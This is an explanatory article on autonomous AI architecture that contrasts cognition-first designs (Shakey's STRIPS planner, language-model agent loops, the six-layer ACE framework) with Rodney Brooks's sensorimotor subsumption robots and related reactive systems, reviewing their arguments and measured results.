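# Cognition-first and sensorimotor-loop designs for autonomous AI: separating thought from action

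## What it means to separate thought from action

An autonomous AI system carries a task through many steps without a person choosing each one. Examples include a warehouse robot that finds a way round a fallen box and a program that takes a bug report, edits the code and runs the tests. Designers disagree about what should be central to such a system. In a *cognition-first* design, planning, imagination and goal-setting are central, and only the lowest part interacts with the world. Other designers start from the *sensorimotor loop*, the continuous cycle in which sensing determines the next action and that action changes what the system senses, and they expect intelligence to grow out of this cycle. The disagreement began among robot builders and has spread to software agents that run on language models. It also matters for safety, because separating the part of a system that thinks from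 the part that acts looks like a way to keep control of the system.

### The parts of an autonomous system

An autonomous system takes in information through sensors. A robot's sensors include cameras, touch switches and wheel counters; a software agent's equivalents include the text of a web page or the error message from a failed command. The system's internal state is whatever it retains from one reading to the next, such as a map or the record of a conversation. A *policy* is the rule or network that turns observations into actions. An *actuator* is any channel through which the system changes the world, such as a motor, a software call or a file write. A voltage on a wheel motor and a payment request to a bank's server are both actuator commands.

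Those parts already make a working system. A thermostat has a sensor, a very simple policy and a switch, and it does not predict the results of its actions. Engineers call this *reactive control*. A *planner* adds *deliberation*, which is computation about possible actions before the system takes any of them. Deliberation requires a *world model*, a component that predicts the result of a given action in a given state. Programmers can write a world model by hand as a list of rules, or train a neural network to make the predictions.

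The same vocabulary fits software and robots. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, treat a mouse click, a call to another program and a robot's trajectory as the same kind of step in one task loop. They define planning and acting by what each contributes to the loop, regardless of which component does it, so one network may do both, and several programs may share one of them. A diagram with separate boxes for planning and acting therefore does not show that the two can be separated in the system itself.

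### Shakey and sense-plan-act

Until the mid-1980s, most robots used *sense-plan-act*. They built a model from sensor data, used the model to make a plan, and then executed the plan. The best-known example is Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International). *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had two motor-driven wheels, a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them. A computer located elsewhere did the planning and communicated with the robot by radio.

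Shakey's world model was a set of logical statements, for instance that a certain door connects two certain rooms. A typical state of its seven-room environment took about 160 of them. The planning program, STRIPS, worked only on these statements. It had a description of each action the robot could perform, listing what must be true beforehand and which statements the action would remove and add. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through a small example that needs two such descriptions:

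| Action | Must be true first | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door d from room x to room y | Robot in x; d connects x and y | Robot's old location | Robot in y |
| Push box b through door d from room x to room y | Robot and b both in x; d connects x and y | Old locations of robot and b | Robot in y; b in y |

The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and door 1 joins the rooms. A person types in a formula stating the goal that some box is in room 1. STRIPS tries to prove the formula from the model and fails. It then looks for an action that would add the facts needed to continue the proof, and finds pushing the box through door 1. The robot must be in the same room as the box to push it, and it isn't, so getting there becomes a new subgoal. Going through door 1 would achieve this, and the conditions for doing so already hold. The finished plan is to go through door 1 into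 room 2, then push the box through door 1 into room 1.

*Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) draws a general distinction between the external world and the robot's internal model of it, and between actions and the robot's descriptions of them. Planning works with the descriptions, so nothing moves at this stage, and problems arise when a description is wrong.

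A second program, PLANEX, handled that problem. After every action, it checked the model against the plan, working backwards from the goal to find the latest point from which the remaining steps could still succeed, and continued from there. This let it skip a step that had become unnecessary by chance or repeat one that had failed. If no such point existed, it called STRIPS for a new plan. In one filmed run, Shakey entered a room and found a box blocking the door to the next. PLANEX substituted different doors into the same general plan and sent the robot round through a fourth room.

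Fikes and his co-authors noted that many problems of execution would vanish if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but they rejected this because it would take too much computation. Without stored plans, the system took about 3 minutes to produce a plan of four actions and about 14 minutes to produce one of seven.

Shakey, the robot that textbooks use to illustrate sense-plan-act, hardly planned at all at its lower levels. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) reproduce its routine for getting through a doorway, a short table of conditions and actions. If the robot is in front of an open door, it drives through; if it is only near an open door, it lines up; if it is near a door of unknown status, it takes a picture of the door; if the door is closed, it reports failure; otherwise, it goes to the door. The program ran the first line whose condition held and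 then started again from the top, which is close to reactive control.

### Open loop and closed loop

A system runs in *open loop* when it acts without correction from what it senses along the way, and in *closed loop* when it uses what it senses to correct itself. Suppose a robot has to drive 10 metres in a straight line and its heading is off by 1 degree. Its sideways error after a distance d is d × sin(1°), so over 10 metres it drifts about 17 centimetres, enough to hit a door frame. If it checks its position every metre and steers back to the line, it starts each stretch on the line and the error never grows much beyond 1.7 centimetres, even though the heading fault is the same.

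Shakey had this problem. It estimated its position by counting the steps of its motors, and the errors added up. According to Kuipers and his co-authors, the team fitted the rooms with dark baseboards that the camera could pick out, and used sightings of them to correct the estimate.

A closed loop doesn't need a planner, since the robot on its 10-metre line could steer by a simple rule. A system with a planner can also run a closed loop, as PLANEX did by checking the plan after each action. But planning does change the interval between corrections. If a system deliberates for fourteen minutes without taking new observations, its information about the world is fourteen minutes old when it moves.

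### The loop in language-model agents

Most software agents now in use consist of a language model and a fairly simple program, called a harness, that calls it repeatedly. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the harness for the company's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model reasons and then outputs either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model outputs a final answer. It may include hundreds of tool calls, and its main product is often the changed files on the user's machine.

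This pattern of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier work had mostly had language models either reason in text or choose actions, and ReAct combined the two. An agent has a set A of actions and a policy that picks the next one from the record of everything it has observed and done. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible language. An item from L is called a "thought". It changes nothing outside the system and only adds to the record the policy uses to pick what comes next. ReAct therefore treats a thought as a kind of action, and the same network produces thoughts and all other actions.

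With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method outscored systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a text game of household chores and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. On a question-answering test it did slightly worse than reasoning alone (27.4 against 29.4 per cent correct). In a sample of answers that Yao and colleagues checked by hand, invented facts accounted for 56 per cent of the failures when the model only reasoned and for none when it could look things up. Faulty reasoning rose from 16 to 47 per cent of failures, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and searches.

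It is less clear that the interleaving itself caused the gains. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) took the household game and moved all the thoughts in the worked examples into one block before the first action. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3 to 43.3 per cent. They concluded that performance depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the task, and little on the interleaving or the content of the thoughts. The results for one of their four models, Claude Opus, fit this conclusion badly. Its success rate fell from 56.6 to 50 per cent when they moved the thoughts, and to 30 per cent when they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. All these models are now several generations old, and ReAct matters today mainly as the origin of the loop.

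### Four kinds of separation

People who argue for or against separating thought from action can mean at least four different things by it.

One kind of separation is in learning, when a system acquires its ability to think without bodily experience. Shakey had this separation in the sense that programmers wrote its action descriptions by hand. A language model has it in another way, because it trains on text before it calls any tools. A robot that learns what pushing does by pushing things does not have it.

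Another concerns *timing*, or whether planning runs apart from control, which is a matter of degree. Shakey planned for minutes and then moved, but *A Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System* (Nilsson, 1973) describes a successor program that deliberately mixed planning and execution at several levels. How much a pause matters depends on the surroundings. A web page usually stays the same while a model reasons, but a robot halfway down a staircase cannot simply stop to plan. Chen and colleagues list this coupling to real time, along with irreversible actions, among the constraints that an agent meets when it moves from computers to robots.

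Separation can also apply to *goals*, where it means that the system sets its own ends and its thinking no longer starts from a person's request. STRIPS produced subgoals, as any planner does, but a person supplied the top-level goal. The same is true when someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug.

The last is *access*, or whether the part that thinks can operate actuators. Running the two parts separately does not by itself limit access. Shakey's planner ran on a different machine from its wheels, but PLANEX carried out whatever plan it received, checking only whether each step was possible. In the Codex loop, the model outputs a request and the harness runs the command, so if the harness grants every request, the model effectively controls the machine. The real limits come from a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, and from rules about when to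 ask the user. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends a stronger arrangement in which a planner proposes a plan and a separate executor carries it out under stricter permissions, with a person approving the high-impact steps.

A design can have any one of these separations without the others, as some imaginary but buildable systems show:

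| Design | Learned without a body | Plans apart from control | Sets its own goals | Cut off from actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with unrestricted permissions, working step by step on a user's request | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot that learned by pushing boxes and now stops to plan each delivery that a customer orders | No | Yes | No | No |
| Robot with no planner that learns by moving and seeks out whatever is new to it | No | No | Yes | No |
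| Surgical controller that learned by moving a robot arm and now only suggests each movement to a surgeon | No | No | No | Yes |

Evidence about one column is therefore weak evidence about the next. Even if a model can learn from text alone how objects fall, it may still perform better with planning and control integrated. And if a separate planner improves performance, that is no reason to think the system is safer, because the planner may still have every permission it requests.

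Four positions recur on how thought and action should relate in an autonomous system. Cognition-first designs, such as the Autonomous Cognitive Entity framework, make planning, imagination and self-set goals the core of the system and leave action to its lowest part. Advocates of the sensorimotor position build intelligence from the cycle of sensing and acting and distrust any central planner, as Rodney Brooks did with his robots of the 1980s. Layered designs fall between these two positions, with a slow planner that decides what to do while a fast controller keeps the machine on course. In the other intermediate position, the system learns a world model from experience and tries out actions inside it before taking one.

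## The case for putting cognition first

The fullest statement of the cognition-first position is the Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) framework, a design for agents and robots that run on language models. In *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*, Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023) want to build "thinking machines with physical skills". Their design runs from moral principles and long-range strategy at the top to motors and software calls at the bottom. They thought companies and open-source developers were combining models ad hoc and hoping autonomy would emerge, so they wanted to offer a blueprint.

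### The six layers of ACE

The layout follows the OSI model, a standard scheme that divides computer networking into layers and hides the details of each from the layers above it. In ACE, each layer directs the one below it and passes information up. The Aspirational Layer, at the top, may also change any of the others. "Telemetry" in the table means automatic status readings, such as a battery level.

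| Layer | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirational | Reports from the other layers, which it can read but not edit | Missions and moral judgements |
| Global Strategy | Missions and judgements; news feeds, telemetry and other context | Strategic documents with objectives, principles and priorities |
| Agent Model | The strategy; telemetry and memories about the agent itself | The strategy, cut down to what the agent can do |
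| Executive Function | The adapted strategy, with its context | A project roadmap with tasks, resources, risks and measures of success |
| Cognitive Control | The roadmap; real-time telemetry from the environment and the agent | The next task |
| Task Prosecution | One task, with definitions of success and failure | Actions in the world, and a signal of success or failure to the layer above |

Shapiro and colleagues illustrate the stack with an imaginary household robot called Jeeves. Its Aspirational Layer holds a constitution in plain English, which begins with general imperatives to reduce suffering and increase prosperity and understanding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights serves as a secondary framework, and Jeeves's mission is to serve its owner and the owner's family obediently. The imperatives outrank the mission, so Jeeves would politely refuse an order that conflicted with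 them and explain why. A language model interprets the constitution, and the layer also monitors the robot's behaviour and the messages between the other layers.

The Global Strategy Layer adapts the mission to the circumstances. It models the home's layout, smells and sounds, the moods of the people in it, and the broader economy and social norms. When clutter builds up and the family reacts badly, the layer sets the goal of tidying the house. The Agent Model Layer then checks that goal against its information about the robot's reach, strength and battery. For instance, Jeeves can wash dishes but lacks the dexterity to repair electrical wiring.

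For the tidying, the Executive Function Layer writes a routine that ranks the areas to clean and specifies the motions and the intended result. If the robot can't make a repair, this layer plans to ask the owners for permission and hire someone. Cognitive Control orders the tasks based on how bad the mess is, who is at home and when the robot has to charge. Task Prosecution vacuums, mops and folds, and compares each outcome with the intended result.

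If a task fails, Cognitive Control can retry it or switch to another, using two mechanisms to decide. *Frustration* tracks the ratio of successes to failures and signals the agent to change its approach when failures pile up. *Cognitive damping* is an internal debate in which the system weighs the arguments for and against each option before picking one.

Shapiro and colleagues are not quite consistent about the top layer's power. They write that the Aspirational Layer can control any layer directly, but also that its output goes only to Global Strategy. If the second statement is right, a moral objection to a task already under way has to pass through four other layers before it reaches the robot's hands.

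### Why put thought at the top

The argument for this arrangement starts from the claim by Shapiro and colleagues that a system can develop imagination, planning and self-direction without physical grounding. Language models already acquire broad knowledge of the world from text, and they can combine it into situations that no text describes. Shapiro and colleagues think that hallucination, the models' tendency to invent things, which most developers regard as a fault, also lets them imagine, as long as something keeps it tied to the situation at hand.

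Advocates of cognition-first designs also argue that they are more general. A controller with a tight loop between its sensors and its motors learns about those particular sensors and motors, which is enough for simple reactive behaviour but of little use elsewhere. A robot vacuum that steers by its bumper can't use that skill to play a character in a computer game. But a planner that reasons about tasks, resources and risks could in principle do both jobs, with a new bottom layer for each. The ACE paper's second example illustrates this with Bob, an imaginary character in the game The Sims 4, who has the same six layers as Jeeves. Bob's mission is to have a large, loving family. His Global Strategy Layer evaluates jobs and bigger houses, his Agent Model Layer records that he has started kitchen fires and steers him away from complicated recipes, and his lower layers carry out a courtship.

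Shapiro and colleagues also make an ethical argument for ACE. In people, a lower process such as the fight-or-flight response can override principles. ACE has no such drives, and all its goals derive from the constitution, so whoever writes the constitution shapes everything below it. Because the constitution is ordinary text, people can read it and many different models can use the same copy. If values are instead trained into a network's weights, they are hard to inspect, and Shapiro and colleagues worry that the network may end up with aims its developers did not intend.

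These claims depend on one another less than their order suggests. A robot that learned everything through its body could still be governed by a written constitution, and a planner that learned only from text could have no ethics. So the argument about ethics might hold even if the claim about grounding is false.

Today's software agents lend some support to the claim about generality. A developer can give the language model in a coding agent a different set of tools without retraining it, and its reasoning carries over to the new setting. This is an easy case, though, because all these tools take text and return text, unlike a robot arm.

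### How ACE differs from LeCun's architecture and CoALA

Shapiro and colleagues define ACE partly by contrasting it with two other designs. One is Yann LeCun's 2022 architecture for autonomous machine intelligence, which plans using a learned world model. The other is CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), which Theodore Sumers and three co-authors published in September 2023, the month before ACE appeared.

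CoALA is a general scheme for describing and designing agents that run on language models. It gives an agent several kinds of memory, a set of actions that operate on those memories or on the outside world, and a procedure for choosing among the actions. Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023), in *DeepThought*, draw on it to explain what language models add to older cognitive architectures, the programs researchers had written for decades to model the mind as a whole. Those programs worked only in domains that could be specified formally, and they needed many hand-written rules. A language model removes much of this work. To build an agent from one, a developer converts observations into text and uses the model's output to choose actions.

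Shapiro and colleagues say that neither LeCun's design nor CoALA has a layer for moral reasoning above all others. The nearest equivalent in LeCun's design is a module that encodes basic drives, and they describe CoALA's treatment of motivation and ethics as more technical than their own. They also find that neither design has a separate self-model or an explicit mechanism for handling failed plans. They mainly object that both designs tie planning and reasoning closely to a particular embodiment, which they think makes the reasoning harder to transfer.

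The comparison relies only on descriptions of the three designs, since nobody had tested them against each other. It is also hard to argue that CoALA ties an agent to one environment. If an agent turns observations into text and text into actions, moving it to a new environment mostly means changing those two conversions. ACE recommends much the same arrangement.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) explains why comparisons of this kind mislead. Two systems may each have a "planner" even though one planner writes text and the other assigns tasks. Fan and Lan therefore treat two mechanisms as a match only when both use corresponding information and respond to it with a corresponding change in control. By that standard, the ACE paper's layer-by-layer comparison establishes little about how the three systems would differ in operation.

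Fan and Lan's catalogue of ten older architectures also casts doubt on Shapiro and colleagues' claim that conventional designs neglect internal cognition in favour of sensorimotor skill. Soar, one of the best known, sets up a smaller problem when its rules fail to settle what to do next, solves it and stores the answer as a new rule. Another, MIDCA, runs a second reasoning cycle that inspects the record of the first, diagnoses failures and changes the method. Shakey's STRIPS planner worked entirely on statements inside a computer. Designers were putting cognition first long before ACE, which mainly adds a language model as the reasoning component and a written ethical code with authority over the rest.

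### The inputs of the upper layers

The inputs that Shapiro and colleagues list for the higher layers contradict their claim that only the lowest layer interacts with the external world. Global Strategy takes in news and telemetry, and in Jeeves it takes in detailed sights, sounds and smells. Cognitive Control receives real-time readings from the environment. The Agent Model Layer reads the state of the hardware and learns by observation and trial and error what the robot can and cannot do. Only the Aspirational Layer has purely internal inputs, and even it depends on what the other layers report.

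Inputs matter most where ACE is supposed to be most independent. The paper's best example of a robot setting its own goal is Jeeves, which tidies the house without being told to. But Jeeves arrives at that goal by noticing clutter and seeing how the family reacts to it. Without that information, it would still have the constitutional goal of reducing suffering, but no reason to tidy the living room.

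The trial and error also weakens the claim about transfer. Unless an engineer writes down the limits in advance, Jeeves has to discover them by trying things and failing. If someone moves the same planner to a robot with different arms, much of the self-model, which describes what the original machine can do, becomes wrong, and so does any roadmap that relies on it. The constitution and the general ability to plan would still carry over.

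A narrower version of the position avoids most of these problems. In this version, outside information can reach any layer, but only the lowest layer can act. ACE then becomes a proposal about timing and about which layer controls the actuators. A strategy can stand for months while the next task changes every few minutes. The upper layers are free of momentary input in the sense that they don't have to respond to it immediately. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but Shapiro and colleagues claim more than this narrower version, which is compatible with the view that the robot learned to think by acting.

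They raise the objection about grounding themselves and call it valid. They acknowledge that language models have no inherent link between words and what they stand for, and can produce any version of reality that fits the statistics of their training text. They argue that context can supply the missing link. Global Strategy gives the model current facts about the environment, and the Agent Model gives it facts about the agent's own abilities. They add that the system should rigorously check the model's outputs.

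This reply deals with missing facts better than with missing understanding. If the model in Jeeves wrongly assumes that the family is out, a sensor reading can correct it. A line of text can also give the model the fact that a glass is standing near the edge of a table, but judging how hard the robot can brush against the table without knocking the glass off may take experience of pushing things. Context helps only if the model can work out what follows from it, and the dispute is about whether text alone can teach that.

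Shapiro and colleagues also mention a more radical reply, model-dependent ontology, which holds that a good model of the world is consistent and useful, whether or not it corresponds to an external reality. An artificial system could then reason in concepts of its own without any grounding, at least in specialised niches. This claim is much narrower than their original one, which was about general intelligence. It is also hard to reconcile with their own Task Prosecution Layer, which compares what happened with what the plan predicted. For example, a consistent plan for opening a drawer will still fail if the drawer is jammed.

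### What people have built and measured

The ACE paper acknowledges that nobody had built the full model in 2023. Each layer is based on existing research or on working industrial systems with a similar function, but the layers had not been run together. Jeeves and Bob are illustrations, and the paper reports no experiments. It proposes several kinds of evaluation, including Atari games, the simulated household AI2-THOR, simulated attacks, mathematical proofs of key safety properties and studies with human users.

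*ACE Framework*, the introductory page of the accompanying open-source project, lists a personal assistant, game characters, an autonomous employee and a self-contained robot as likely applications. The project had 1,440 stars and 205 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub by autumn 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. By then its owner had archived it, and the last change to the code was in March 2024.

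At least one team built a demonstration. In a GitHub discussion, *Using ACE Framework*, the team reported that ACE used too many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and users pay for, to be practical until models became faster and cheaper. In the meantime, they recommended ETHOS, a smaller program that sits between the language model and the memory system and checks whether the agent is following a code of ethics. ETHOS uses the same imperatives as ACE without the six layers.

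The developers complained about cost but gave no figures for how well the agent performed. Cost may matter less now that coding agents such as Codex call a model many times in one task. But nobody appears to have published measurements of how well a complete ACE system performs, so there is no evidence that its six layers do better than a single model in a loop with the same constitution in its prompt. That comparison would be fairly easy to run, but it would have to include the added expense of passing each decision through several models and the errors that might arise if one misreads the output of the one above.

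Parts of the design have fared better than the whole. Fan and Lan examined eight general frameworks for running language agents and 42 more specialised systems, not including ACE, as they stood in July 2026. They found working versions of several functions that Shapiro and colleagues assign to the middle layers, including recovering from failure, scheduling resources and asking for help when uncertain. Developers had often arrived at these independently of older cognitive architectures.

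However, no system in the review combined a lasting intention with rules for reconsidering it and the authority to change the method in use. ACE needs something very similar if its top-level mission is to persist through months of changing circumstances below. Fan and Lan do not claim that this combination would improve performance, and no second person had yet independently checked their classifications.

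### A cognition-first driving planner

The only later system known to use the term "cognition-first" and report measurements is a planner for self-driving cars, described in Sang's *Constructing the Umwelt* (2025). The title comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used *Umwelt* for the world as it exists for a particular animal. A tick's world consists of warmth, hair and the smell of butyric acid. Sang argues that a driving system should likewise represent only what matters to its next move, and that many current planners waste effort reconstructing the whole scene.

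The planner receives a 224-by-224 bird's-eye grid of the road from a separate perception system. It compresses each frame into 16 short lists of numbers, which Sang calls the belief. It then uses the last four frames, which cover two seconds, to predict the next set of 16 lists, the intent. A final stage turns the belief and intent into a path for the following eight seconds. The only error signal in training is the difference between this path and the recorded one.

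Sang tested the components by adding them to a plain network. The average error was 0.881 metres without them, 0.572 with the compressed belief and 0.378 with the predicted intent as well. In a variant that also considered several possible motions, the error was 0.388 metres, but it rose to 1.029 when Sang trained the network to make its predicted numbers match those from the real next frame. This fits the argument against making planners do reconstruction. But these tests were open loop. They compared a proposed path with a recorded one, and no car drove the proposed path. The training and test frames also came from the same pool of 360 driving scenarios.

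Results were different in closed-loop simulation, in which the car follows its own plan. The tests used nuPlan, a public benchmark that scores driving out of 100. In each pair of scores below, the first comes from runs in which other vehicles replay their recorded movements, and the second from runs in which they react to the car. Sang's planner scored 88 and 90 on 12 difficult scenarios from a small subset, but 30 and 35 on the full standard set. On the full set, Diffusion Planner, which also learns from data, scored 90 and 83, and IDM, a planner with hand-written rules, scored 76 and 77. Of the other learned planners in the comparison, only a stripped-down version of GameFormer did worse than Sang's.

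Sang used only about an hour and a half of driving data and gave the network no information about the car's own speed or state, which may partly explain the low scores. Even so, the scores provide no evidence that this kind of planner drives better than others. Sang also reports signs of spontaneous intelligence. In one run, the car missed a lane change, recovered at the edge of the road and then began what Sang calls free exploration, but a car that had lost its route and kept driving would look much the same.

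Sang's planner also isn't cognition-first in ACE's sense. It receives a fresh view of the road at every step, learns from recorded driving and sets no long-term goals. Sang rejects Shapiro and colleagues' starting premise, writing that language models lack the loop of sensing and acting, and that describing the world in words is a fundamentally different kind of intelligence from moving through it. The planner's poor closed-loop scores therefore don't refute ACE's claim about grounding, and good scores wouldn't have confirmed it.

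### Related designs without the claim about grounding

Researchers still hope that one architecture can serve many kinds of agent. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a theoretical design, with three modules around a shared store of knowledge, for both a driving agent and one that communicates in language. The driving agent's abilities are physical and constrained by physics and traffic laws, while the communicating agent's are linguistic and constrained by protocols. Even if the same design fits both, this only shows that the design is general. Transfer in the stronger sense that Shapiro and colleagues have in mind would mean that what one agent learned improved the other.

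Other designers also want systems that direct themselves, as ACE is meant to, but give experience of the world a larger role. Oliveira and colleagues doubt that language models will acquire agency just by getting bigger, because a model's weights stay fixed after training and each new conversation starts from an empty record. Their DeepThought architecture resembles ACE in having a supervisor above separate modules for language, vision, hearing and a world model. The supervisor decides which of the modules' outputs deserve attention. Unlike ACE, DeepThought is driven by the goal of understanding the world better. A learning module is rewarded for actions that improve the world model's predictions, and it suggests such actions to the supervisor. This proposal, too, has not been tested experimentally.

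In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) list seven capacities that they think current AI lacks. Several, such as self-monitoring, initiative and the ability to revise goals, resemble ideas in the ACE paper. The list also includes embodied feedback. They argue that a system which learns only from fixed datasets never experiences the consequences of its mistakes and so can't properly test its assumptions. They base this argument on comparisons with the brain. It is too broad for software agents, which do see their commands fail and try again, but it applies more strongly to a household robot like Jeeves, whose mistakes are physical.

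*Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) goes further and proposes starting an agent with a set of built-in reflexes instead of trying to build human-level cognition directly. The agent would then pass through a sensorimotor stage modelled on early childhood, and its higher abilities would develop from there.

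## The case for the sensorimotor loop

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also wanted to start from reflexes. He thought engineers could build the rest of intelligence on top of them without adding a central planner, and from the mid-1980s he tried to show this with small mobile robots. He made his main philosophical argument in *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), which he had finished by 1987.

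### Evolution and abstraction

Brooks based his argument on how long each part of intelligence took to evolve. Vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, but people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. For most of the time in between, animals were evolving the ability to move around a changing world and sense it well enough to survive. Brooks inferred that this ability was the hard part, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple once it existed.

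Hans Moravec, who worked at Stanford on an early camera-guided robot called the Cart, noticed a similar pattern in machines. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. His explanation was also evolutionary. He argued that evolution has refined our brains for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is so recent that we are still bad at it.

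The paradox supports only half of Brooks's inference. It suggests that perception and movement are harder to engineer than reasoning, but if a computer can play checkers well without being able to see or move, at least some reasoning doesn't need them. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) similarly concedes that although the way human minds are organised is enough for intelligence, nobody knows whether it is necessary.

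Brooks also accused AI researchers of doing the hard part themselves. A program of the time might represent a chair by two facts, that a person can sit on it and that a person can stand on it. These are enough to solve a puzzle about reaching bananas that hang from a ceiling. But a robot in a real room starts with patches of light and shade. It has to work out which patches belong to a chair, and that the chair's height matters for this task but its colour doesn't. A researcher who gives the program the two facts has already done this work, and the program only has to search through a few possible moves. Brooks thought the researcher's part, abstraction, was the essence of intelligence. Shakey's builders had done some of it by painting each face of a block a different colour so that the camera could find the edges.

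### Dividing a robot by activity

Sense-plan-act divides a robot by function, into parts for sensing, modelling, planning and moving. The robot can't do anything until a version of every part exists, and improving one part may mean changing its neighbours. Brooks instead divided his robots by activity. Each part connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles.

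Brooks also gave up the central model, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". A robot can use its sensors to check whether a chair is in its way, and their readings are more up to date than any stored description. Brooks, *New Approaches to Robotics*, reports that one pass through the sense-plan-act cycle often took one to five minutes or longer. He attributed most of the delay to perception and model-building, and believed that planning took relatively little computation, although Shakey's team had recorded planning times of many minutes.

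Brooks instead proposed the *subsumption architecture*, which *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes in detail. A designer builds a complete control system for the simplest behaviour, debugs it thoroughly and never changes it. The designer then adds another layer, which can read signals inside the layer below and override some of them.

### How Allen worked

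Allen, the first subsumption robot, was about 43 centimetres wide and 76 centimetres tall, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Most of its computation ran on a separate machine, linked by radio. It had three layers:

| Layer | What it senses | What it computes | Effect on the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Sonar distances | A push away from nearby objects; whether something is straight ahead | None, since it is the lowest |
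| Wander | The total push from the avoid layer | A new heading every ten seconds or so, adjusted to miss obstacles | Replaces the avoid layer's turn commands |
| Explore | Whether the robot is idle; open space; wheel counts | A distant place to head for and the direction that leads there | Pauses wandering, then replaces its headings |

Each layer consists of small programs, or modules, which send messages along fixed connections that Brooks called wires. A higher layer can intervene by *suppression*, in which a message on an extra wire replaces a module's usual input for a set time, or by *inhibition*, which blocks a module's output without replacing it.

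In the avoid layer, one module turns the sonar readings into a map of obstacles around the robot. Another treats each obstacle as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, a third module sends a command to turn and drive away. A collision module sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through a doorway.

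The wander layer picks a heading, combines it with the repulsive force and sends the result as a turn command, which suppresses the command from the layer below. If the heading points at a desk, the desk's repulsion shifts the heading to one side.

The explore layer activates when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It inhibits wandering so that the robot stays still, and looks for a corridor of free space. Brooks meant to use two cameras for this, but the software wasn't ready, so he used sonar. The layer then sends headings to the module in the wander layer that steers round obstacles, so it needs no obstacle avoidance of its own. It uses wheel counts to track how far the robot has actually moved.

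If a higher layer fails, the lower ones keep working, because a higher layer can affect them only by sending messages. If the explore layer crashes, its messages stop, the suppression expires and Allen goes back to wandering. If the wander layer crashes too, Allen still avoids obstacles. The lower layers don't have to detect the failure, because they have been running the whole time.

This protects a robot better against a higher layer that stops sending commands than against one that keeps sending bad commands, since a bad command replaces the good one from the layer below. Allen had some protection in the second case because the halt signal had its own connection to the module that drove the robot forward, and the higher layers did not interfere with it.

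Faulty sonar readings sometimes produced a goal on the far side of a wall. Allen drove towards it until the goal's attraction and the wall's repulsion nearly cancelled out, and then stopped. The explore layer detected that the robot was idle and began searching for a new corridor. Allen therefore abandoned the goal, although no part of the robot represented it as impossible to reach.

Allen hit nothing over several hours in a laboratory and a machine room, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. He later claimed that Allen had performed better than Moravec's Cart on comparable tasks, with much less computation. He also acknowledged that Allen's tasks were of a different kind from Shakey's; Allen never had to deliver a particular box to a particular room.

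### Acting with almost no memory

Brooks's student Jonathan Connell took the approach further with Herbert, a robot that collected drinks cans. Its modules kept no information for longer than three seconds and sent no messages to one another. They coordinated by sensing the physical effects of one another's actions. The module that found cans with a laser scanner drove the robot up to one and stopped. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started reaching when the wheels were still. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also carry off a can that a person handed to it. Herbert usually found its way back without a map by following one set of turning rules when its hand was empty and another when it was holding a can.

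The robot picked up cans more than 100 times in tests. Brooks mentions only one demonstration of the whole job, from search to return. He says the main limit was that the robot's chips worked loose, on average within 15 minutes.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, similarly argued that most of daily life is routine activity that involves little planning or problem-solving. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which bees chase the player's character. Pengi had six markers that it could place on things in the game, and its rules referred to roles, such as "the bee that is chasing me now", whereas a traditional program would have named and tracked each bee. If another bee took over the chase, the same rule still applied. This way of referring to things is called *deictic representation*, from the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends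 on the speaker's situation. A network of logic gates turned information from the markers into suggested actions and picked one by a fixed order of priority.

Pengi stored only the positions of the markers. But it could predict the result of some actions, such as launching a projectile, so even this program looked ahead a little. It also received the objects in the game as ready-made icons. Agre and Chapman had therefore done some of the abstraction for the program, as Brooks accused other researchers of doing.

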